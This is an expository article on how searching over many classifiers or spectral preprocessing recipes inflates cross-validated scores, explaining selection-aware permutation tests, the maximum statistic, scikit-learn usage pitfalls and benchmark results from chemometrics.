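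One experiment compared 40 candidates, four types of classifier with ten settings each. The winner was chosen by five-fold cross-validation on 12 volunteers, and the other 12 were kept as an untouched test set, called a lock box. Over 1,000 repetitions with new shufflings and new groups, the winner had a mean AUROC of 0.516 on the data used for choosing and 0.500 on the lock box.

The inflation of 0.016 is small because each score was an average over 12 people and many pairs of moments in the recording, which removes much of the noise, and because many candidates were similar. But even a small average inflation can produce a misleading picture. Hosseini and colleagues show one repetition, picked by hand, in which the winner appeared to detect the number of digits well after they had vanished from the screen, which researchers could have mistaken for a trace of working memory. A statistical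 test found significant clusters in the winner's results but none in the lock box.

Inflation was much larger when the search used earlier scores to build new candidates. In *I tried a bunch of things*, an earlier version of the paper, Skocik, Collins and colleagues (2016) summarised each recording by its strength in 64 frequency bands and searched for the best weight for each band. They started with ten random sets of weights, kept the set with the highest cross-validated AUROC, made nine slightly altered copies of it and repeated the process 200 times. Each round split the same recordings into new folds. They kept 15% of the trials in a lock box, whose scores never influenced the search.

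On shuffled labels, the average AUROC over 15 searches rose from 0.50 to 0.63, while the lock box score went from 0.52 to 0.49. On the true labels, which these simple summaries could predict only weakly, if at all, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.59 and the lock box score ended at 0.48. The search appeared to make steady progress in both cases. Drawing new folds each time did not prevent this inflation, because the recordings stayed the same and the weights were adapting to their chance features.

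Hosseini and colleagues repeated this kind of search 16 times on shuffled labels, with 400 rounds in each. To test the final scores for significance, they shuffled the labels another 1,000 times and retrained the classifier each time, keeping the weights already chosen instead of repeating the search. All 16 searches gave scores significantly better than chance on the data used for choosing. Only one gave a significant score on its lock box, which is about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

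## How should a permutation test be run when the score came from a search?

A permutation test measures how often an analysis would score at least as well as it did if the labels were unrelated to the measurements. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, reruns the analysis each time and compares the real score with the shuffled ones. Boulesteix and Strobl's baseline is the median of such shuffled results, while the test uses all of them to compute a p-value. Golland and Fischl applied the method to classifiers of brain scans in 2003. Chemometricians call the shuffling y-randomisation.

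If the score is the best of many, the rerun has to include the search:

1. Fix the whole analysis, from labelled data to a single score. This includes the preprocessing, the list of candidates and the rule for picking the winner.
2. Run it on the true labels and record the score, T.
3. Shuffle the labels among the samples, leaving each sample's measurements unchanged.
4. Run the whole analysis on the shuffled labels and record the winner's score. The winner may be a different candidate each time.
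5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B shuffled scores, for instance 999.
6. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (1 + B).

If 20 of 999 shuffled scores reach T, p is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021. The 1s are added because the true labelling is one of the possible arrangements. When the labels are unrelated to the measurements, the true arrangement is as likely as any other, so T is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores and has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50. Without the 1s, p would be zero whenever no shuffled score reached T. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that a valid p-value cannot be zero in practice when the null hypothesis is true.

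### The null hypothesis and Ojala and Garriga's second test

The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that, given the measurements, every assignment of the labels to the samples was equally likely. For 100 unrelated blood samples, this means that the measurements carry no information about the disease. A small p-value is evidence that they do carry some and that the classifier could use it. A large p-value may mean that there is no relation or that these classifiers could not detect it.

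Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, treat this as the first of two tests. The second leaves the labels alone and shuffles each feature's values separately within each class. Patients' values for a gene stay among patients, so the gene on its own is as informative about the disease as before, but the relations between genes within each class are lost. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent of one another within each class, and a small p-value suggests that the classifier relies on combinations of features.

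Suppose two genes are either both active or both inactive in every patient, while exactly one of them is active in every healthy person. If each gene is active in half the people in each group, neither predicts the disease alone, but the pair predicts it perfectly. Shuffling within classes destroys the pairing, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. If one gene were enough to predict the disease, the same shuffling would barely lower the accuracy, and p would be large. The classifier would still be good, but a simpler one that ignored combinations might do as well. A researcher who reports the best of many candidates has to repeat the search in this test too.

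### Testing the winner alone or the whole search

A fixed-pipeline permutation refits only the candidate already chosen. A selection-aware permutation repeats the search under every shuffling, as in step 4.

Suppose the best of the laboratory's 50 recipes had scored 63% instead of 78%, with half the samples from patients and with independent errors. The standard error for one recipe that guesses is five points, so 63% is 2.6 standard errors above chance. Under the normal approximation, the probability that one such recipe scores at least that high is about 0.005, which is roughly the p-value from a fixed-pipeline permutation. The probability that at least one of 50 guessing recipes does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0047)^50, or about 0.21. (The exact binomial probabilities are 0.006 and 0.26.) To get p below 0.05, the best of 50 recipes needs 66 correct answers out of 100, compared with 59 for a recipe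 fixed in advance.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the difference on simulated wearable-sensor data. Each of 40 participants contributed between 8 and 30 recordings with 12 features each. About 42% of the participants had positive labels, but the labels had no effect on the features, so every significant result was a false positive. Alve chose a winner from one, four or eight candidates and tested its AUROC both ways at the 5% level.

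| Candidates | False positives, fixed pipeline | False positives, search repeated | 95th percentile of shuffled AUROC, fixed pipeline | 95th percentile, search repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.667 | 0.715 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.667 | 0.719 |

With one candidate, no selection takes place, so the two tests are the same. With eight, the fixed-pipeline test compared the winner's score with a distribution whose upper tail was about 0.05 too low. Eight independent candidates would have produced a false-positive rate of about 34%, so a rate of 24% is plausible for candidates that make some of the same mistakes.

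Each row comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The rate of 0.240 is six false positives in 25, which would happen about once in 800 times if the true rate were 5%. The result for four candidates is three in 30, which could easily be chance.

The gap may also differ in size for other searches. Alve's main analysis chooses among candidates inside each training set, and the resulting score should average about 0.5 on meaningless labels. In the simulation, repeating the search gave an average of 0.557 with eight candidates. A similar shift appeared in real data, and Alve could not rule out that pooling the outputs of different kinds of classifier partly caused it.

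Repeating the search does not always change the conclusion. Alve also analysed a public data set of wrist movements from 23 people with depression and 32 without, where the AUROC was 0.928. Over 23 shufflings, the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs was 0.676 for the fixed pipeline and 0.715 for the repeated search. No shuffled score came near 0.928, so both tests gave the smallest p-value that 23 shufflings allow, 1/24 or about 0.042.

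Some researchers shuffle only the test labels and keep the classifier's predictions fixed. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) did this 100,000 times for a classifier that tried to identify which of ten digits a person was silently saying. The classifier got 22.6% of 1,000 test examples right, while 99% of the shufflings gave at most 12.2%. This is a valid way to test one trained classifier on an untouched test set. If the researcher used the test scores to choose the classifier, this permutation test has the same flaw as a fixed-pipeline permutation. The flaw would hardly matter at 22.6%, because that score is about 13 standard errors above chance.

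*MegNIST* tested one particular trained classifier. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) considers whether any classifier could learn to tell two groups apart, and argues that the whole procedure, including training, must then be repeated for each shuffle of the labels. A search is part of that procedure, so it must be repeated too.

### Testing every candidate with the maximum statistic

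When a search simply keeps the highest score, the selection-aware permutation is an example of the maximum statistic, a method that Westfall and Young described in 1993 for testing many hypotheses at once. Under each shuffling, the researcher scores all the candidates on the same shuffled labels and records only the highest score. The 95th percentile of these maxima is a threshold that applies to every candidate. Each candidate also gets its own p-value:

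p for candidate j = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as high as candidate j's score) / (1 + B)

The candidates can be layers of a network or moments in time, as well as different kinds of classifier. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) scores classifiers of climate simulations year by year and takes the highest accuracy across years from each shuffling. It sets its threshold at the 80th percentile of these maxima, which gives a one-in-five chance of a false alarm somewhere in the series.

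The Bonferroni correction also allows for the 50 candidates, by multiplying the p-value by 50. In the laboratory's example it turns 0.0047 into about 0.23, close to the 0.21 from the maximum. But if the errors of any two recipes have a correlation of 0.9, the p-value from the maximum falls to about 0.025, while the Bonferroni value stays at 0.23. They differ because shuffling preserves the similarity between the recipes, which Bonferroni ignores. *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) chose the maximum statistic over a refined version of Bonferroni for 260 simultaneous tests, expecting more power, meaning a better chance of detecting real effects.

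If none of the candidates has found anything real, the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. *GLOW* (2026), which presents a method for finding regions of an image that differ between groups, calls this weak control. If some candidates do carry information, keeping the same limit on false claims about the others requires that the others' scores behave as they would if no candidate carried any. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies the maximum statistic, with 499,999 shufflings, to searches for patterns in language models' failures, and explicitly does not claim that this condition holds for every search. For the laboratory, a small p-value for the winner is good evidence that the measurements are related to the disease, but it doesn't show that the winning recipe is better than the runner-up.

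The maximum also works badly when some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose 25 candidates are scored on 50 examples each and another 25 on 400. When the labels are shuffled, the best score in the first group averages about 64% if the candidates' errors are independent. A score of 60% on 400 examples would therefore look ordinary, although it is four standard errors above chance. *GLOW* has the same problem with image regions of different sizes and adjusts each region's statistic before taking the maximum. For classifiers, the simplest remedy is to score every candidate on the same examples. Otherwise, the researcher can divide each score's distance from chance by its standard error before comparing candidates.

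### The same function can run either test

scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, implements Ojala and Garriga's first test. It accepts any object with a *fit* method, shuffles the labels, refits the object and scores it by cross-validation. The kind of permutation therefore depends on what the researcher passes in.

If the object passed to the function is the winning classifier with its settings filled in, the function refits only that classifier on each shuffling, which is a fixed-pipeline permutation. If it is a search object such as *GridSearchCV*, calling *fit* runs the whole search, so the function repeats the search on each shuffling. Either way, the function returns a score, a list of shuffled scores and a p-value. The official worked example, scikit-learn's *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, passes in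 one support vector machine with fixed settings. That is correct for the example because it involves no search, but a researcher who copies the code after a search will run the wrong test.

Passing in a search object also changes which score is tested. The function runs the search inside each outer training set and scores the winner on the remaining fold, which gives a nested cross-validation score. The laboratory instead published its highest cross-validated score. To test that score, the chemists would need to write a short loop that shuffles the labels, fits the search object to all 100 samples and records its best score. Both tests are selection-aware, because each compares a score with scores computed in the same way on shuffled labels.

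### What to shuffle and what to repeat

Labels must be shuffled at the level at which they were assigned. When a label belongs to a person who contributes many records, all of that person's records must receive the same shuffled label. In Alve's simulation, with 20, 40 or 80 participants and no effect, a standard test that treated individual recordings as independent gave significant results in 70% to 80% of studies. Shuffling labels across whole participants gave significant results in 2.5% to 10%, which is compatible with the intended 5% given the 40 to 60 studies behind each figure. Adding participants did not fix the record-level test's false positives, because each new participant also brought more near-duplicate records.

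In other experiments, the label changes within a person. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) had many recordings of different imagined speech from each participant, so it shuffled labels within participants and reran the same pipeline. The paper warns that the resulting p-values are too small for individual participants, and it relies on other tests to decide whether accuracy exceeds chance. It uses the shuffled runs mainly to check that the pipeline does not create a signal, which would push the average shuffled score above chance. That check suits scores that should be unbiased, but not the highest of 50 scores, which is above chance on average even in a correct analysis.

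*Discriminative calibration* (2023) similarly reports that, for simulated data that come in batches, the test was valid when labels were shuffled within each batch but invalid when they were shuffled across all batches. The same rule applies to matched pairs, families and hospitals that contribute patients in different proportions.

scikit-learn has a trap here. Its *groups* argument shuffles labels among the records within each group, and does not move a label from one whole group to another. If every record from a participant has the same label, shuffling within participants changes nothing, and p comes out at or near 1. Leaving the argument out shuffles records individually, which treats them as independent. A researcher with one label per participant therefore has to write the shuffling separately, or reduce each participant to a single row of data.

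Every step that uses the labels has to run again after each shuffle. Suppose the chemists use the true labels to pick 20 promising measurements before starting the test. The shuffled runs would then use measurements chosen to fit the true labels, so the true score would look exceptional even if the measurements were pure noise. Label leakage before the split therefore makes the p-value too small as well as the score too high.

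Even the folds can depend on the labels, because researchers often stratify them, giving each fold about the same proportion of every class. Alve at first kept the folds built from the true labels, and the shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.471. Building new folds after every shuffling raised the average to between 0.49 and 0.50, where it should be. The old folds had biased the comparison in favor of the true labels. If the folds do not depend on the labels, they can stay the same, as they did in *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026), which repeated its tuning and nested cross-validation under each of 200 shufflings.

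The division into folds can be part of the search too. In a second data set, with smartphone records from 38 students, Alve's AUROC varied from about 0.62 to 0.82 across six ways of dividing the students into folds. A researcher who tries six divisions and reports the best has to do the same for every shuffling of the labels.

The shuffled analyses also have to use as many samples as the real one, with the same class sizes. If the chemists saved time by shuffling only 50 of their 100 samples, the standard error of a chance-level score would be 7.1 points instead of 5. A single recipe's score of 63% would then have a p-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.005. Taking the shuffled scores from a larger data set would make p too small. Shuffling existing labels keeps the class sizes fixed, whereas tossing a coin for each label would let them vary.

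### Cost

The laboratory's fixed-pipeline permutation test, with ten folds and 999 shufflings, requires 10,000 fits, counting the run on the true labels. Repeating the search over 50 recipes each time raises that to 500,000. Testing the nested score takes about five million fits if the inner search also uses ten folds. At a tenth of a second per fit, the three tests take 17 minutes, 14 hours and almost six days on one processor. The shufflings are independent, so they can run in parallel.

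Using fewer shufflings saves time, but it raises the smallest p-value the test can produce and makes the estimate less precise. With 20 shufflings, Boulesteix and Strobl could not have obtained a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate's standard error is about 0.02 with 99 shufflings and 0.007 with 999. Alve used 201 shufflings or fewer in the real-data tests and regards 999 as standard for a main result.

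A fixed-pipeline permutation test can sometimes make the longer test unnecessary. When the search keeps the highest score from a fixed list of 50 recipes, the best score under any shuffling is at least as high as the chosen recipe's score under that shuffling. Repeating the search on the same shufflings therefore can't lower the p-value. If the fixed-pipeline p-value is already above 0.05, the chemists can stop, because the longer test would not make the result significant. If all 50 recipes have the same distribution of scores under shuffling, the selection-aware p-value is at most about 50 times the fixed-pipeline one, so a fixed-pipeline p-value well below 0.001 would be enough to show significance at 0.05. For p-values in between, the chemists need to repeat the search.

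Grisel (2017), in *Permutation-test-score*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, calls the test useless for a model with 90% accuracy, which is plainly better than guessing. He recommends it for small or noisy data, such as when a model reaches 52% accuracy on two balanced classes. This advice is sensible for large data sets, but a high score is less reassuring after a search on a small one. On 20 examples, the best of 50 independent guessing classifiers would score about 75% on average.

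### What a small p-value does not show

A selection-aware permutation test corrects the p-value but not the reported score. With balanced classes, the chance that any of 50 recipes guessing at random would reach the laboratory's original 78% is less than one in a million. The chemists would be right to conclude that the measurements contain information about the disease, but the 78% would still be eight points too high.

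The p-value is also a poor measure of usefulness. According to the scikit-learn user guide, even weak structure in the data can produce a small p-value, because the shuffled data contain no structure. On an untouched, balanced test set of 10,000 examples, 52% accuracy is four standard errors above chance, but the classifier may have no practical use.

A large p-value does not prove that the labels are unrelated to the features. In Alve's smartphone data, only seven of the 38 students had depression symptoms above the chosen cutoff. The AUROC was 0.636, and nine of 57 shuffles scored at least as high, which gives p = 10/58, or 0.17. A moderate effect is hard to detect with so few positive cases.

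Like Boulesteix and Strobl's baseline, the test accounts only for choices that are repeated in the rerun. It also cannot detect confounding, where something else differs between the classes. If the laboratory measured all the patients' samples in the morning and all the healthy samples in the afternoon, a classifier could learn the instrument's drift over the day. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the time of day as well as with the disease, so p would be small. If each session had included both groups, the chemists could have shuffled labels within sessions, which preserves the link with time. When the sessions match the classes exactly, no shuffling can separate the effect of the disease from that of the drift.

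Alve looked for confounding in the wrist-movement data, where five of the 23 people with depression were hospital inpatients whose movements might reflect ward routine. Without those five, the AUROC was 0.927, and none of 112 new shufflings of the remaining 50 participants reached it, giving a p-value of 0.009. People with depression also had shorter recordings, averaging 17.1 days against 22.7 for the others. Matching participants on recording length lowered the AUROC to 0.890. Alve gives no p-value for this because the shuffling would have to stay within the matched groups, and that analysis was unfinished.

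## How does the choice of spectral preprocessing inflate results in chemometrics?

The laboratory's search over 50 preprocessing recipes is routine in chemometrics. Chemometricians work mostly with spectra, which record how strongly a sample absorbs, reflects or scatters light at many wavelengths. They use a spectrum to predict a class, such as patient or healthy, or a quantity, such as the protein content of grain. When they predict a quantity, the score is an error, so reporting the lowest error among the recipes understates the true error. Recording a spectrum can take seconds, but every sample used for fitting also needs a label or a reference value from a slower analysis, so data sets are usually small.

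Spectral data sets also tend to have more wavelengths than samples. In *Reframing Preprocessing Selection as Model-Internal Calibration in Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, Beurier, Reiter and colleagues (2026) assembled 61 data sets for predicting quantities from near-infrared light, with a median of 402 samples and 1,023 wavelengths. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 data sets of Raman spectra, which show how a sample's molecules shift the colour of laser light. Its data sets have a median of 235 spectra and 1,901 points per spectrum, and one has 14 spectra of 11,084 points each.

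### Latent variables

With more wavelengths than samples, ordinary linear regression can fit any set of labels perfectly, including shuffled ones. Partial least squares (PLS), the standard method in the field, avoids this by compressing each spectrum into a few latent variables. A latent variable is a weighted sum of the intensities at all the wavelengths. Let X be a table with one row per sample and one column per wavelength, and let y be the list of reference values, both with their averages subtracted. The weights of the first latent variable are

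w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

A wavelength therefore gets a large weight if its intensity rises and falls with the reference values. PLS uses the latent variable to predict y, removes the part of X that the latent variable accounts for, and repeats the calculation on what remains. The classification form, PLS discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), codes two classes as 0 and 1 and assigns each sample to a class by whether its predicted value is above a threshold.

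A PLS model with too few latent variables misses real patterns, and one with too many fits noise. With n training samples, PLS can use at most n − 1 latent variables, and at that limit it usually reproduces the training labels exactly. Researchers normally choose the number by cross-validation, so a chemist who uses only one preprocessing recipe may still be comparing 20 models with different numbers of latent variables.

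### How recipes multiply

Raw spectra differ for many reasons unrelated to chemistry. Coarse powder scatters light differently from fine powder, instruments drift, and fluorescence adds a broad background to Raman spectra. Analysts preprocess spectra to try to remove these differences before fitting a model.

Scatter correction puts spectra on a common scale. Standard normal variate (SNV) subtracts each spectrum's average and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplicative scatter correction (MSC) models each spectrum as an offset plus a multiple of a reference spectrum, usually the average of the data set, then subtracts the offset and divides by the multiplier. Baseline correction estimates the slowly varying curve underneath the peaks and subtracts it.

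Savitzky–Golay filtering reduces noise by fitting a low-degree polynomial to a short window of the spectrum, keeping the polynomial's value at the centre, and then moving the window along by one point. Keeping the polynomial's slope instead gives the first derivative of the spectrum, which removes a constant baseline offset. The second derivative also removes a linear slope in the baseline.

Suppose the chemists try Savitzky–Golay filters with ten window widths, three polynomial degrees, and a choice of smoothing, first derivatives or second derivatives. That makes 90 settings. Three options for scatter correction and three for the baseline bring the total to 810 preprocessing recipes. Trying each recipe with 1 to 20 latent variables gives 16,200 candidates.

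Many of these are identical or nearly so. With a symmetric window, polynomials of degree 2 and 3 give exactly the same smoothed value, and degrees 3 and 4 give the same first derivative. If the degrees are 2, 3 and 4, the 90 settings contain only 60 different filters, except near the ends of the spectrum. Neighbouring window widths also give similar results, so the candidates' errors are strongly correlated and the inflation is well below what 16,200 independent candidates would produce.

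Published searches are on a similar scale. Beurier and colleagues compared 600 combinations of preprocessing steps for each data set. Reiter, Cornet and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data*, searched in two stages. For PLS they tried 24 recipes, kept the best three, and tried 12 extensions of each. These 60 recipes, with up to 30 latent variables each, made 1,800 candidates. Any of the original 24 could have reached the second stage, so 288 recipes could have been selected.

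RamanBench includes one set of microgel measurements in 14 versions, made by applying each of seven kinds of preprocessing to both the whole spectrum and a narrower region. The best model's R², the share of the variation in the reference values that its predictions account for, ranged from 0.08 to 0.34. All seven whole-spectrum versions did better than all seven narrow ones, and that difference is probably real. Among the whole-spectrum versions, R² still varied from 0.23 to 0.34. A chemist who reported only the 0.34 could not tell from these scores how much of its lead over the other versions was luck.

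### Fitting a step and choosing a recipe

Preprocessing can bias a held-out score if the researcher fits a step using the held-out samples or chooses the preprocessing method by its held-out score.

SNV and a Savitzky–Golay filter with fixed settings process each spectrum using only its own values, so they cannot leak information from the held-out samples. MSC can leak it if the average spectrum it uses as a reference includes those samples, and so can scaling each wavelength by its standard deviation across the whole data set. Orthogonal signal correction is riskier because it uses the reference values to identify and remove unrelated variation. Running it on all the data before the split leaks the held-out labels, the same error that Ambroise and McLachlan found in gene selection.

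Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, suggests that validation imitate the way the model will be used. Standard normal variate (SNV) scaling may use a new sample's own average and standard deviation, because both can be computed from that sample alone. An average across samples has to come from the training data, because the other future samples won't be available when the model is used.

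Preprocessing steps that ignore the labels can bias the held-out error in either direction when run on the whole data set, although statisticians have often considered this safe. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) demonstrates the bias with simulations. In one, each sample had 100 measurements, five of which varied five times as widely as the rest. Moscovich and Rosset kept the ten measurements with the highest variance across the training and held-out samples together, then fitted a linear regression. Over 100,000 runs, the average held-out error was higher than the error on new data, so selecting measurements this way made the model look worse than it was. This tended to select measurements with unusually large values in the held-out samples, which produced large errors. In another example, the bias changed direction as the noise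 increased.

This does not contradict Datta and Miranda Soberanis, who found that picking gene measurements by variance did not inflate their results. The effect depends on the data, the preprocessing step, the model and the sample sizes. Moscovich and Rosset also describe earlier work on gene measurements by Hornung and colleagues. In that work, running principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few weighted sums, on all the data made cross-validated errors too low. A standard method for normalising gene measurements caused no substantial bias.

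The practice is common even in prominent journals. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation to assess predictions, and seven of them had first run some label-free preprocessing on the whole data set. A simple remedy is to learn the preprocessing from the training samples in each fold, fit the model to the preprocessed training samples, and then apply the same preprocessing to the held-out samples.

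Savitzky–Golay filters with fixed settings are not fitted to the held-out samples, but the best held-out score among 50 such filters is still inflated. A statement that "all preprocessing took place inside the training folds" therefore does not rule out selection inflation unless the recipe was also chosen inside those folds.

### PLS-DA on meaningless labels

Simulations on pure noise show that choosing the number of latent variables is enough to produce a large inflation. Each simulated data set had between 14 and 118 samples and between 2 and 100 measurements per sample. The samples were split evenly between two classes that did not differ, so the true accuracy was 50%. The reported accuracy for each data set was the highest cross-validated accuracy among the numbers of latent variables tried. Results were averaged over at least 1,000 data sets of each shape.

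With four-fold cross-validation, the average reported accuracy reached 67% for unrelated measurements and 70% when every pair had a correlation of 0.9. Neighbouring wavelengths in a spectrum are strongly correlated, so the 70% figure is more relevant to chemists. Larger samples reduced both the average inflation and its variation. With only 18 samples, some runs gave accuracies above 90%.

The inflation peaked when there were about as many measurements as training samples, then fell as measurements were added. The selected PLS-DA models also had the most latent variables at the peak. With many more measurements than samples, the first few latent variables can already fit the training labels almost perfectly, so adding more barely changes the predictions. The candidates then make nearly the same mistakes, which probably explains why choosing among them inflates the score less.

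Inflation peaks when the number of wavelengths is close to the number of samples. A full spectrum with 1,000 wavelengths and 100 samples is well past this peak, and cutting the spectrum to 90 wavelengths moves it close to the peak. Past the peak, adding samples can also increase inflation, because it brings the two numbers closer together. This happened with real mass spectra from cancer patients and healthy people. Randomly picked measurements had no predictive value on separate samples, yet leave-one-out cross-validation gave accuracies above chance, and the inflation grew with sample size when the number of measurements was fixed and larger than the number of samples.

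The type of cross-validation also mattered. Leaving out one sample at a time gave the most inflation near the peak, and four-fold cross-validation gave the most away from it. Averaging over 80 random splits reduced the inflation. The bootstrap inflated results least at the peak. It draws each training set at random with replacement, tests on the samples not drawn, and averages over many draws. With 50 samples, its inflation never exceeded three points.

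Averaging over many splits probably helps here because PLS-DA near the peak changes considerably when a few training samples change. It helps less when most of the noise comes from the samples themselves, as in Combrisson and Jerbi's experiments, where repeating the cross-validation barely reduced the variation. The three-point limit applies to a search over latent variables alone, and adding hundreds of preprocessing recipes would give the search more chances to find a lucky score.

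The same comparison on gene measurements from 295 breast cancer patients used 70 genes and 71 training samples, close to the worst possible combination. Leave-one-out cross-validation again overstated accuracy the most, and its noisy selection also produced the least accurate models on 100 separate patients. With 100 bootstrap draws, the internal and external accuracies did not differ significantly. The external accuracies may also be too high, because researchers originally chose the 70 genes using data from this collection, but the internal accuracies share that advantage, so the gap is still informative.

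### Shuffling the responses

Chemists who design drugs have a similar problem. In quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) studies, they predict a compound's biological activity from numerical descriptors of its structure, such as its weight, charge or shape. Software can calculate hundreds of descriptors for each compound, and the chemists pick the few that fit best. They often check the result by y-randomisation, which here means shuffling the activities among the compounds.

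The check is much stricter if it repeats the choice of descriptors. Suppose a chemist has 20 compounds and 100 unrelated descriptors, and keeps the descriptor with the highest R² on those compounds. If the chemist shuffles the activities and refits only that descriptor, the median R² is about 0.03. If the chemist searches all 100 descriptors again after each shuffle, the median is about 0.34.

An R² of 0.30 on the true activities would look impressive compared with the first figure but ordinary compared with the second. Its p-value would be about 0.01 if the descriptor were fixed in advance, but about 0.7 if it were the best of 100. This is again the difference between fixed-pipeline and selection-aware permutation, and it is especially large in QSAR because there can be many more candidate descriptors than compounds.

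Real molecular descriptors are correlated. For example, heavier molecules tend to be larger. Replacing the descriptors with independent random numbers would remove this correlation and usually give a higher best R² than shuffling the activities.

Camacho recommends checking a complete analysis for mistakes by running it on null examples, which are shuffled or random data with no real relationship. He generated 20 samples with 1,000 measurements each and responses unrelated to any of them. When he selected measurements using all 20 samples and then applied double cross-validation, the chemometric name for nested cross-validation, the model appeared to predict fairly well. The apparent predictive power disappeared when he moved the selection into the inner loop. Double cross-validation did not prevent the error in the first analysis because he had selected the measurements outside it.

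He also shows why a cross-validation curve needs a baseline. In another null example, with 20 samples and ten measurements, the PLS model with two latent variables had the lowest error of the PLS models. But a model with no latent variables, which predicts the average response for every sample, had a lower error than any of them. A chemist who plotted only the PLS models would have chosen two latent variables without noticing that none of the models beat this baseline.

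In 2012, Szymańska and colleagues proposed a scheme for PLS-DA that combines double cross-validation with permutation. The inner loop chooses the number of latent variables, and the outer loop tests the resulting classifier on samples not used in that choice. The researcher then shuffles the labels and repeats both loops many times. Camacho, who assesses the scheme in detail, worked with colleagues to extend it to a version of PLS-DA that also requires choosing how many measurements to use.

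Double cross-validation corrects the accuracy estimate and permutation tests supply its p-value, but both require every choice to be made inside the inner loop. If a chemist runs the whole scheme on each of 50 preprocessing recipes and reports the best result, that outer score is inflated again because it was used for selection.

With small samples, the method that scores best may do so by chance. Camacho simulated 20 samples with a weak signal and compared four variants of PLS by double cross-validation, repeating the comparison ten times. One variant scored best in the first repetition and another in the second. Plain PLS came last in both but scored best in the ninth. The two variants with the best overall results did not differ significantly.

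The scheme also cannot test conditions that the data don't cover. If one technician measured every sample on one instrument in one week, splitting the samples cannot show how the classifier would perform under other conditions. Camacho therefore treats a good result as a way to find promising candidates, which still need testing on new batches or in another laboratory.

### What recipe searches gain on external test sets

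In a recent benchmark, Beurier and colleagues tested whether searching over recipes improves predictions on samples that the search never used. For each data set, they kept an external test set out of every choice and selected recipes by five-fold cross-validation on the rest. On 32 data sets, they compared the full search over 600 recipes with plain PLS, tuning only the number of latent variables for PLS. The median ratio of the search's test error to that of plain PLS was 0.992, so the search typically lowered the error by less than 1%. It did better than plain PLS on 19 of the 32 data sets, which could easily be chance.

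For ridge regression, which keeps all the wavelengths but penalises large weights, the median ratio was 0.962, again with 19 wins. Applying one popular recipe, SNV followed by a first derivative, to every data set brought no systematic gain for either method. The search chose different recipes for different data sets, and none won more than 10% of the time.

These ratios measure the real gain from searching, not selection inflation, so the winning recipe's cross-validated error could still look much lower than that of plain PLS. The medians also don't show that scatter or baseline correction made a substantial difference for some data sets, including measurements of sugar in berries and of amylose, a form of starch, in rice.

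Beurier and colleagues also tested a much smaller search. A Savitzky–Golay filter with fixed settings multiplies every spectrum by the same matrix, A. The weights of the first latent variable for the filtered spectra are then proportional to AXᵀy, so a program can calculate Xᵀy once and apply each filter to that one vector instead of to every spectrum. Choosing among nine such operations this way took a median of 1.2 seconds per data set, versus 711 seconds for the full search, and gave similar test errors.

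The smaller search still chooses by cross-validation, so selection inflation remains, but there are fewer candidates. Nine operations, each tried with different numbers of latent variables, give about 135 candidates, compared with about 1,500 for a bank of 100 operations. The larger bank did not predict better on held-out data. Using the √(2 ln K) approximation, Beurier and colleagues estimate that the larger bank would raise the inflation by a factor of 1.22 if the candidates were independent. The exact multipliers give a factor closer to 1.3.

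Preprocessing made more difference for TabPFN, a neural network that was trained on millions of artificial tables and makes predictions for a new data set without further training. Reiter and colleagues chose among 30 preprocessing recipes by cross-validation and scored the winner once on an external test set. Across 25 groups of data sets for predicting quantities, the chosen recipe did better than raw spectra in 22 and worse in two. On 12 classification data sets, raw spectra ranked slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

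Where the chosen preprocessing did worse than raw spectra on the test set, Reiter and colleagues conclude that cross-validation had overestimated its performance. That is plausible, but test scores are noisy too. Preprocessing that is truly better will sometimes do worse on a small test set, so we can't tell from a single loss which explanation is right.

Both near-infrared benchmarks kept a data set's original test set if it had one. Otherwise they used SPXY, which picks calibration samples spread widely over the range of spectra and reference values. The test set is then made up of the remaining samples, which tend to lie inside that range and may be easier to predict than randomly chosen samples. Camacho warns that systematic sampling of this kind does not resemble real use. This sampling probably affects the absolute errors more than the comparisons between recipes, because every recipe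 is tested on the same samples.

Koddenbrock and colleagues asked how much the best possible choice of recipe could improve scores. They ran three traditional methods with 11 recipes and compared three ways of choosing among them. The default was the recipe used in the main benchmark. The fixed best was the recipe with the best average rank over all targets (a target is one class or quantity to predict). The third way picked the best recipe for each target, using that target's own test score. The table gives average scores on a scale where the best model for a target scores 1 and the median model, or anything worse, scores 0.

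| Method and task | Default | Fixed best | Best for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS, classification | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| PLS, quantities | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Linear model, classification | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Linear model, quantities | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| k-nearest neighbours, classification | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| k-nearest neighbours, quantities | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

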